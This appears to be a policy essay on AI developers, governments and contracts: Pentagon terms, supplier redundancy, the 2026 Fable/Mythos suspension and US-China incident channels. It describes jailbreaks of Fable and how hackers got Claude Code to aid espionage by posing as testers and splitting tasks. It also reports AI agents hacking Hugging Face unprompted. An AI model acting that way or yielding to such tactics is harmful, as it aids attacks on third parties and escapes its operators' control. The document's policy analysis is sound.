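The clause on permitted uses should include examples, because both sides may agree to ban "mass surveillance" but mean different things by it. Suppose an agency buys location records from two million phones and uses the model to look for three smugglers. The model has to process everyone's movements to find them. If the parties agree before signing on whether this counts as mass surveillance, they won't have to settle it in the middle of an investigation.

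Meeting section 2(c) depends largely on where the model runs. A developer can always switch off a model that runs on its own computers, whatever it has promised, but it can't switch off a copy that the government holds on its own machines, as with the military version of Claude. The memorandum allows agencies to rely on "contractual clauses or other means", but a clause only gives the developer a reason not to switch the model off, so an agency needs its own copy for work where an interruption could kill people.

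A local copy makes it harder for the company to enforce its limits. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, so it had to trust the Pentagon to obey the bans. The parties could let an inspector with the right clearance, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, check a sample of the records each year and tell the company only whether the agency had kept to the terms. This would give the company some assurance without giving it a role in operations.

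An exit clause cannot fully protect a company from its government. Agencies generally cannot sign away powers that Congress gave them, so a promise never to designate a company a supply-chain risk might not hold up in court. But a contract can state that refusing new terms is an ordinary commercial disagreement, and require the agency to give written reasons and consider milder measures before taking further action. Such a clause would have helped Anthropic in court, even if it had not stopped Hegseth.

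A company's best protection is to have plenty of other customers. Anthropic told the court in March that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, yet by November it had gone public at a value of almost $2 trillion. A small developer that earned 80% of its income from the Pentagon could not have refused for long. Before taking on a large government contract, a company should work out whether it could survive losing that contract.

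### Microsoft in Israel and Starlink in Ukraine

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft began a review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft said it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It also said it had examined its own business records and not the customer's data. It continued to provide Israel with cybersecurity services.

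The case shows that a cloud provider can withdraw one service from one military unit while continuing the rest. It also shows that a provider may know little about how customers use its service, since Microsoft acted only after journalists reported the surveillance. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first report, so the withdrawal probably did little to interrupt its work. A provider that wants its terms to prevent abuse therefore has to check how customers use its service before providing large amounts of storage.

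After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's forces came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and had no comparable alternative. That September, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet because he feared the war would escalate. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a 2022 counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

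The refusal over Crimea concerned new coverage, which is different from withdrawing a service already in use. A contract needs to deal with both, as well as payment. In October 2022 Musk said SpaceX could not fund the service in Ukraine indefinitely, though he soon reversed himself. Before the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine in 2023, Ukraine relied on donations and purchases by different parties, many of them outside the country. An army whose allies pay for a service should make sure that their contract names it as the user and gives it a direct right to notice before any change.

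On 24 July 2025, a software fault interrupted Starlink around the world for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front. Good contract terms would not have prevented this, and having thousands of terminals did not help because they all depended on the same network.

### How much protection a second supplier gives

The effect of a shared weakness is easy to calculate with illustrative numbers. Suppose an agency has a 5% chance of losing any one supplier in a given year. If it has two suppliers and their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is:

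0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Now suppose that both models run on the same cloud, which has a separate 2% chance of failing. The agency loses both models if the cloud fails, or if the cloud survives and both suppliers fail for their own reasons:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.0025) ≈ 0.0225, or about 2.2%

The shared cloud makes a total loss about nine times as likely.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing every supplier |
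|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% |
| Two independent suppliers | 0.25% |
| Two suppliers with a 2% shared risk | About 2.2% |
| Three suppliers with a 2% shared risk | About 2.0% |
| Two suppliers with a 1% shared risk | About 1.2% |

Adding a third supplier on the same cloud gives an agency little extra protection. The agency gains much more by halving the risk its suppliers share, perhaps by keeping a copy of one model on government machines. It should therefore find out what its suppliers have in common before paying for another.

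Adding a second independent supplier also raises the chance of losing at least one in a year from 5% to almost 10%. The second supplier helps only if the agency can switch quickly. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude, even though it had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors. An agency can prepare by running part of its work on the second model all year and practising with the first one switched off.

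The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, and it says all four agreed. A good first step would be to record how long each team took to replace Claude and what went wrong.

NSPM-11 criticises earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to bring in advanced models from several companies. Having several suppliers can protect an agency when one goes bankrupt, raises its prices or refuses a task, and it gives officials a stronger position in negotiations. But those suppliers may still rely on the same clouds and chips. The seven companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms include three of the main cloud providers and Nvidia, whose chips many of the others use.

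A multi-vendor rule also makes companies more dependent on the government, because the government can replace any one of them more easily. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. When one company insists on a limit and its competitors do not, the agency can buy from the competitors, so the limit has little effect on what the military does. That is reasonable if the limit is one company's eccentric preference. But if Americans want firm limits on AI surveillance or autonomous killing, Congress would have to write them into a law that binds the agencies, whichever company supplies the model.

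## Keeping the trust of foreign customers, staff and the public

Having many customers outside government protects a developer from official pressure, but those customers may leave if they think the company serves one state. Foreign buyers worry that American agencies will read their data, that the US government will cut off a service they rely on, or that American competitors will get better models sooner. According to heise online's *Digital Sovereignty*, the German industry association Bitkom found that 49% of companies feared losing access to software and platform services, and 41% feared having to hand sensitive data to US authorities.

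Favouritism is a reasonable worry too. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the first 12 partners that Anthropic chose for its Mythos model were all American technology or financial companies. A company that is close to a government can also lose the goodwill of its staff, some of whom oppose military work or are foreign nationals.

### How Anthropic's models went offline

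US officials were already uneasy about foreign access to Mythos. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off the firm's access when officials asked. Press reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, add that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the next launch.

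On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hacking. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

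On Thursday Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it during a call on another subject. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

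| Friday 12 June, Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials discuss the model |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| About 1 pm | Officials give the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| During the day | Amodei defends the safeguards in three calls with senior officials |
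| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access |

The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to withdraw Fable. Anthropic's source said the company was told of a national security threat on the 1 pm call but was given no details. Officials also claimed that Amodei was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, which the company called "absolutely false".

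In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either of two AI models to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order also applied inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Checking would have been difficult for its business customers too, because employees could reach the models through other software, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

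It was also unclear whether the order was lawful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, customers receive a model's answers but never its weights, and export rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. Commerce could reply that customers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. But the regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners from every country.

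### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

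Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

The government also had serious arguments. Fable was a Mythos-class model with safeguards, and Anthropic had described models of that class as too dangerous for general release. If the safeguards failed, anyone with an account might be able to use Fable's hacking abilities. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings, which officials regarded as "proof". David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix or withdraw Fable. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the source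 close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

Officials could also point to UK AISI, which had developed a jailbreak within hours of getting access to Fable. After two more days, it could sometimes make the model carry out several malicious steps in a row, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). This was more worrying than Amazon's example because it suggested that a determined attacker might get much further. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

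It was therefore reasonable to ask for a short pause while specialists checked the safeguards, but a ban based on nationality was a poor response to a jailbreak. American criminals could still type the same prompt, while a British hospital lost a tool for fixing its software. The ban would make more sense as a response to the dispute over who had Mythos abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it and said the rules did not require them to.

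### Eighteen days of suspension

Commerce lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them:

- 13–14 June: Sacks writes that the problem "should be easily resolved". Senior Anthropic technical staff travel to Washington.
- 15 June: Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials.
- 16 June: The talks end without an agreement.
- 17 June: Amodei and President Trump attend the same discussion at the G7 summit in France. Amodei urges the leaders not to "splinter" in how they regulate AI.
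- 18 June: Members of Congress write to Lutnick about the new use of export controls. Politico reports that the two sides are working on a deal.
- 23 June: A legal technology company sues the government over the order.
- 26 June: Lutnick allows Mythos 5 to return to a list of named organisations, and lets their foreign employees and Anthropic's use it.
- 30 June: Commerce lifts the remaining controls on both models.
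- 1 July: Fable returns worldwide.

To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and these then go to the older model Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to argue that Anthropic protected the launch version carelessly.

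The company also made four broader commitments:

- The government gets earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping the evaluators.
- Anthropic tells officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and sends them its threat reports before publication.
- It sets up teams for joint research and supplies computing power for government tests.
- It works with competitors on a shared voluntary security standard.

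Anthropic says this list combines existing work with new proposals. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" but does not explain it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which promises the government required. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That wording will not reassure a foreign customer who wants to know whether the US government decides what Anthropic may sell.

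Anthropic also proposed scoring future jailbreaks on a scale it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have helped officials and the company discuss the jailbreak's severity rather than whether Amodei was taking the problem seriously.

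### What foreign governments and customers did

Foreign politicians reacted immediately. A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. According to SiliconANGLE, the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. In France, Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the ban a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral, the country's leading AI developer.

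Some accounts of the damage seem exaggerated. The security firm ESET said critical systems across Europe had "just… stopped" (quoted in Kiara, 2026, *A survey by the ifo Institute shows high awareness of the risk*). But Fable had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. A longer-established model would have been much harder to replace overnight.

The European Commission proposed Europe's main sovereignty policy on 3 June, nine days before the suspension order (*Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). The package would bar cloud companies that fail new sovereignty criteria from certain sensitive work, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*. It also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.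 DigiconAsia reports that negotiations with the European Parliament and member states will probably take 18 to 24 months, so the package could not change many purchases by the end of 2026.

Surveys suggest that most companies are not in a hurry either. In July, the research institute ifo asked 5,600 German firms about their dependence on American technology. Kiara reports that 88% used American cloud, software or AI services and 31% depended on them strongly, but only 32% considered this very risky. Among firms aware of the risks, 42% planned to do nothing. In another survey, cited by Fortune (2026), 43% of respondents put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty when choosing systems.

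Large European companies often prefer using several suppliers to relying on a purely European supplier. Traders Union's *European firms reduce reliance on American AI providers* reports that Siemens and Renault told a Paris conference they already combined American, European and Chinese models, so this was not a response to the suspension.

The best available figures on actual use come from Vercel, an American company that routes software developers' requests to AI models. *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 11% of Vercel's traffic in April and 29% in June. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that their share reached 36% in July and a record 62% on 22 August.

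These figures are weak evidence that customers are leaving to escape American control. The growth began before the order, and Vercel links it mainly to price in its reports. Much of the traffic went to China's DeepSeek, and a European buyer using DeepSeek's hosted service would still depend on a foreign power. Vercel's figures are also not broken down by country, and they cover only customers who use its own service.

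Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, then returned to 65% in July. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) found that Fable's daily use returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten teams using it in July were new to it. That could be true even if every early customer returned. For example, if 100 teams tried Fable in its first four days and all of them were among 1,000 teams that used it in July, nine in ten of the July teams would be new.

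There is strong evidence of political anger and some evidence of worry among companies, but no clear evidence yet of lost foreign sales. Contract renewals due in 2027, especially in the public sector, will be a better test. Europe also has few substitutes. According to Respublica, the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and China 35, while Europe produced only a handful.

### Access for allied governments

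After Mythos first appeared in April, foreign governments and companies pressed Anthropic for access so they could secure their own software. The June order made no exception for allies. When Commerce began restoring access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, American organisations got it back first. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for Project Glasswing's international partners.

The US government has some reason to be cautious, because a partner in a friendly country may be owned by a hostile country or share data with it. But allies are vulnerable if they plan their defences around a tool that officials can withdraw without explanation. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing process. Allies should therefore not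 assume that June's suspension was a one-off.

Some Europeans have proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, according to Fortune. Pooling would give them more bargaining power and a place to run open-weight models, but it would not quickly produce a model as capable as Mythos.

### Protests by staff and users

Staff may react strongly to their company's military work. In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

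The signatories were less than 5% of the workforce, but they included people whom Google could not easily replace. But their success was limited. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. By spring 2026, Google had accepted any lawful military use on classified networks.

Staff protested again in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. By 27 February, more than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting those limits. The Google signatories were only about 0.2% of the company's staff, but that share is a poor measure of opinion, because many who agreed may have feared for their careers and many others never saw the letter. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the company's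 Pentagon agreement.

Some users objected as well. TechCrunch, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported that American deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February, to almost four times the previous day's number, just after OpenAI announced the agreement. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The deletion figure doesn't show what share of users left, and people can delete an app without cancelling a subscription, or reinstall it later.

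OpenAI changed the agreement within days to add the ban on deliberately tracking Americans, and Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. The protests probably contributed to this change. The evidence of lasting commercial damage is weaker. After what the press called a sluggish start to the year, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in part of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, according to figures Willison quoted. The boycott may have contributed to the slow start, but nobody has shown that it did.

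Foreign-born staff have a different grievance, because the June order barred many of Anthropic's own employees from a model they had helped to build. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus thought the order would persuade Chinese-born researchers to go home. No figures on departures have appeared, but a developer that recruits worldwide should take the possibility seriously. Cooperation can also embarrass staff at the company that raises the alarm. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic.

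### What a company can promise

A company cannot promise to disobey its own country's laws, but it can tell customers and staff what it does for the government voluntarily, and it can reduce the damage when the government compels it to act.

| Measure | What it offers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | Evidence of how often the company gives governments customer data | Secret demands, and informal sharing that the company does not count |
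| Regional hosting | Local storage, and some protection from faults elsewhere | Orders from the parent company's government |
| Equal terms for allied governments | Protection from favouritism by the company | Export controls that override the terms |
| Published use limits | A standard against which staff and customers can judge the company | Secret exceptions and later changes |
| Staff consultation | Early warning of objections | Contracts that most staff may not read |

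A transparency report should count compulsory and voluntary disclosures separately. If a company has received 12 court orders but has also volunteered details of 4,000 accounts, reporting only the orders would mislead customers. American law lets companies report many national security demands only in broad ranges, so the report can never be complete. The company can still publish its rules for sharing data voluntarily and let an outside auditor check whether it follows them.

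Customers also need to know what data the company keeps. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this is a drawback for customers. The records help to catch attackers, but a government could demand them. A hospital or foreign ministry might reasonably ask for a version with shorter retention in exchange for closer checks on who uses it.

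Companies can easily overstate how much regional hosting protects foreign customers. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, US authorities can demand data that an American company controls even if the company stores it in Frankfurt. Encrypting stored records with a key that only the customer holds gives better protection, but an ordinary model still has to process requests unencrypted. European servers would not have kept Fable running in June either, because the Commerce order also covered transfers of the model within a single foreign country.

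A tested replacement would have helped more, because a company that had already tried its software with Opus 4.8 could have switched that night. For essential work, a customer should also keep an open-weight model on its own machines. That model may be less capable, so the customer should decide beforehand which tasks it can handle.

Equal terms would give allied governments access to new models on the same day as similar American agencies, under the same security requirements. The developer and both governments should agree in advance how to check an organisation's ownership. Such an agreement might have avoided the dispute over the Korean firm. The contract could also require the developer to tell allies at once about any restriction and apply for a licence on their behalf. Lutnick's letter allowed applications, so allied users could have sought to regain access without depending on Anthropic's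 wider negotiations, although Commerce could still have refused.

A company's published use limits should apply to government contracts as well as ordinary accounts, or the company should state where they differ. It can promise 90 days' notice before it loosens them, so that customers and staff have time to object or leave. It should also tell users when a safeguard changes an answer. Fortune reported that Anthropic had apologised, before the suspension, for initially hiding when some of Fable's safeguards applied. If users cannot tell whether a model has refused, failed or been set to give a weaker answer, they may suspect government influence even where there is none.

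Staff consultation works best before the company signs a contract. A small elected panel could examine the proposed uses, record its objections and report to the board, but management would still make the decision. Employees should also be able to decline military work without losing pay or promotion. Foreign nationals may be the most worried, but they usually cannot get the clearance to read a classified contract. The company can at least give them an unclassified list of the uses it has ruled out and let them choose a cleared colleague to check the contract against it.

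## Using cooperation to prevent escalation between states

A developer that sells its models around the world may be the first to notice an incident that one government could mistake for another's attack. When tensions are high, that mistake could make a conflict worse. This danger is plausible but has not yet been documented. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said there was still a lack of concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or prolong a war, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He wants governments to work out such scenarios before they need them.

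### Four ways an incident could worsen a conflict

Hackers can route an attack through another country's computers and copy the methods of that country's intelligence service. The victim may then retaliate against an uninvolved state. If the hackers used an AI model, its developer is the first to know which accounts gave the instructions, what they asked for and how they paid, but it usually doesn't know whether the names on the accounts are real. It is too early at this stage to name a country in public, but the developer should warn the targets at once and send the account details to its own government's cyber agency, which may recognise the attacker.

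An AI agent can also attack somebody without being told to. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. If they had broken into a Chinese military network during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese officers would have had little reason to believe that nobody in Washington had ordered it. The best evidence of who was responsible would have been in OpenAI's logs. A developer in this position should stop the agents, warn the victim, preserve the logs and phone the official in its own government who can reach the other government. It has to act quickly, because the other side's automated defences might respond before any human has looked at the incident.

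In March 2022, during the war in Ukraine, a deepfake video showed the country's president telling his soldiers to surrender. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) describe the case in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop run by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. They expect fakes that can hold a conversation, and series of fakes released between real events to make a false history believable. A developer that keeps logs or marks its output can check whether its own model made a recording. It should first tell the government whose leader the fake imitates, since that government can issue the most convincing denial, and then the platforms spreading it. Finding no match proves little, because the forger may have used an open-weight model on a private machine.

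A sudden advance in AI can look like preparation for an attack. Shoker and colleagues mention sensors good enough that submarines can no longer hide, which would weaken a state's ability to answer a nuclear strike. A state that expects to lose that ability may be tempted to act while it still has it. The closest real case is the cryptography disclosure of December 2026, which left many foreign governments unsure which codes were weak. No government is known to have responded with force. A developer knows about such an advance months before anyone abroad. It should tell its own government first, and the two should agree on what to tell rivals as well as allies before rumours spread.

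### Measures that companies can take

Confidence-building measures are practical steps that make states less likely to misread each other. They date from the Cold War, when rivals set up direct phone lines and invited observers to military exercises. They are usually voluntary, so states can start small and change them as the technology changes. Participants at the workshop considered which measures could work for AI, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face helped write the proceedings.

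| Measure | What existed by December 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | A US-China agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents | Any public sign that the channel works, and a role for companies |
| Incident sharing | National channels, the Frontier Model Forum's exchange and public databases | An international body that rival states trust with reports |
| Model documentation | Developers' own reports on their models' abilities and limits | Reliable outside checks on those reports |
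| Content provenance | An industry standard for recording where media came from, and watermarks | Marks that nobody can remove or forge |
| Joint exercises | Cyber exercises among allies | Regular exercises that include AI companies from rival states |

A hotline doesn't help if the other side won't answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. One researcher cited in the proceedings thought Chinese officers mainly wanted to avoid blame for a mistake. Others thought the Chinese military saw measures like hotlines as a disadvantage that made brazen behaviour seem normal. If fear of blame was why the call was refused, the first message about an AI incident should probably go from one technical team to another, with log entries and no accusation, so that a junior official could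 accept it without having to decide anything.

There is no agreed definition of an incident that should be shared. Workshop participants distinguished a dangerous new ability in a model from large-scale misuse, but did not decide what would count as either. A better test for preventing escalation is whether another state could reasonably take the event for a deliberate act. The participants thought a body like the emergency response teams that already handle computer attacks could collect the reports, though it would need money and enough staff to check them. Some suggested rewarding states that take part with access to shared data, but according to the proceedings this may not attract the United States or China, which already have plenty of data.

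Model documentation can help a foreign government understand what a system is for and how it fails. But outsiders find such documentation hard to check, and a developer may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. Documentation for a commercial model also reveals little about a version modified for military use. States that won't describe their military systems could still publish who must approve them and which abilities require extra approval, since this gives away much less.

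Provenance tools attach a record of origin to a picture or recording, while watermarks hide a signal in it. Saving an image in a common compressed format removes some watermarks. A forger can also add an AI watermark to a genuine recording so that a real order looks fake, which could be as dangerous in a crisis as a fake order that looks real. Governments can start attaching provenance records to their own official statements before every AI developer adopts these tools.

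In 2022, more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries attended Locked Shields, a cyber-defence exercise hosted by a NATO centre. Such exercises mostly bring together countries that already trust each other. Rivals would learn more from exercising together, but Shoker and colleagues warn that even a simulation can be hard to organise where trust is low. A useful exercise between rivals would have a developer's engineers prove to a sceptical foreign official that no human had ordered an AI agent's attack, and would time how long this took.

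The workshop left out cyber risks because other forums already covered them. That choice looks worse in hindsight, since the best-known AI incidents between 2023 and 2026 were cyber-attacks. A company that adopts these measures needs to connect them to the cyber channels it already uses.

### Where companies and states meet

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) started its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics in 2024, with Microsoft as a partner. The roundtable is meant to bring companies together with diplomats, military officers and academics from both rival and friendly states. It has produced policy papers and priorities for governing military AI, including building trust and keeping people responsible for decisions. It has no power to settle disputes and does not run a crisis line.

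The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce declarations that companies can help shape but only governments can sign. The declarations have become more detailed, but they have lost the two signatories that matter most for AI, the United States and China. Both countries endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. Neither country signed the third, in Spain in February 2026, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did.

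Companies wrote the Cybersecurity Tech Accord themselves in 2018. More than 100 have joined, including Microsoft and Meta. They promise to protect customers everywhere and not to help governments launch cyber-attacks on innocent civilians and businesses. In 2023 the group also published principles against firms that sell hacking services. The promise is useful as a public standard, but nobody enforces it, and members can still do a good deal of military work because it only rules out attacks on "innocent" targets.

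The most important channel is between Washington and Beijing. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks produced little. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they agreed to try again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, supported further talks because a model built in either country can be misused to cause catastrophe anywhere.

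In September the United States proposed that it and China notify each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. The arrangement could cover an autonomous system's action that might be mistaken for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. At their Washington summit later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

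In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, saying that "no major military operation" should start without a person, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's official news agency reported only that Xi wanted the countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Each side could therefore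 describe the commitment differently in a crisis, including what counts as a "major" operation.

Companies have no announced role in the US-China channel, and The Straits Times lists their absence as one reason to doubt it will work. An American official who receives a Chinese warning about a rogue AI agent will probably have to phone the developer to learn what happened. Each developer should therefore give the government a contact who answers at any hour, has the authority to shut a system down and can release logs to a foreign government with official permission.

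There is no public evidence that any of these forums or measures has prevented an AI-related conflict. They may still be useful, since a crisis that fades after a phone call leaves little evidence and both governments might keep the call secret. But for now the case for them rests on common sense and the history of older hotlines, which includes the unanswered call of 2023.

### Anthropic's accusation against a Chinese state group

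In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using its Claude Code tool to break into other organisations. It spent ten days investigating, closed the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and informed the authorities. On 13 November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which blames "a Chinese state-sponsored group" it calls GTG-1002.

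The hackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Claude searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but got into only a handful. Claude also made things up, such as passwords that didn't work.

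The report explains the hackers' method in some detail, but The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that it did not disclose how Anthropic had identified them. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some of the evidence in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and their targets fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not reveal.

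The overlap with earlier groups is the strongest of these reasons, if it is as close as Klein suggests. The working hours are weak evidence. An impostor could easily copy them, and if he meant Beijing time, people in Taipei and Singapore keep the same hours.

Many specialists were unhappy with how little they could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others recognise the same attacker. Without them, Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, other organisations could not tell whether the same hackers had attacked them. He contrasted the report with a warning about Chinese espionage from CISA and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations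 that had agreements with it, which helped some defenders but did not make the accusation more credible to the public.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers could have used a private model. She argued that they must have wanted to be seen because they chose a closely watched American one, Anthropic's Claude, perhaps to send Washington a message. If she is right, Anthropic delivered that message for them when it made the hacking public. But the hackers may have chosen Claude simply because they found it better at the job.

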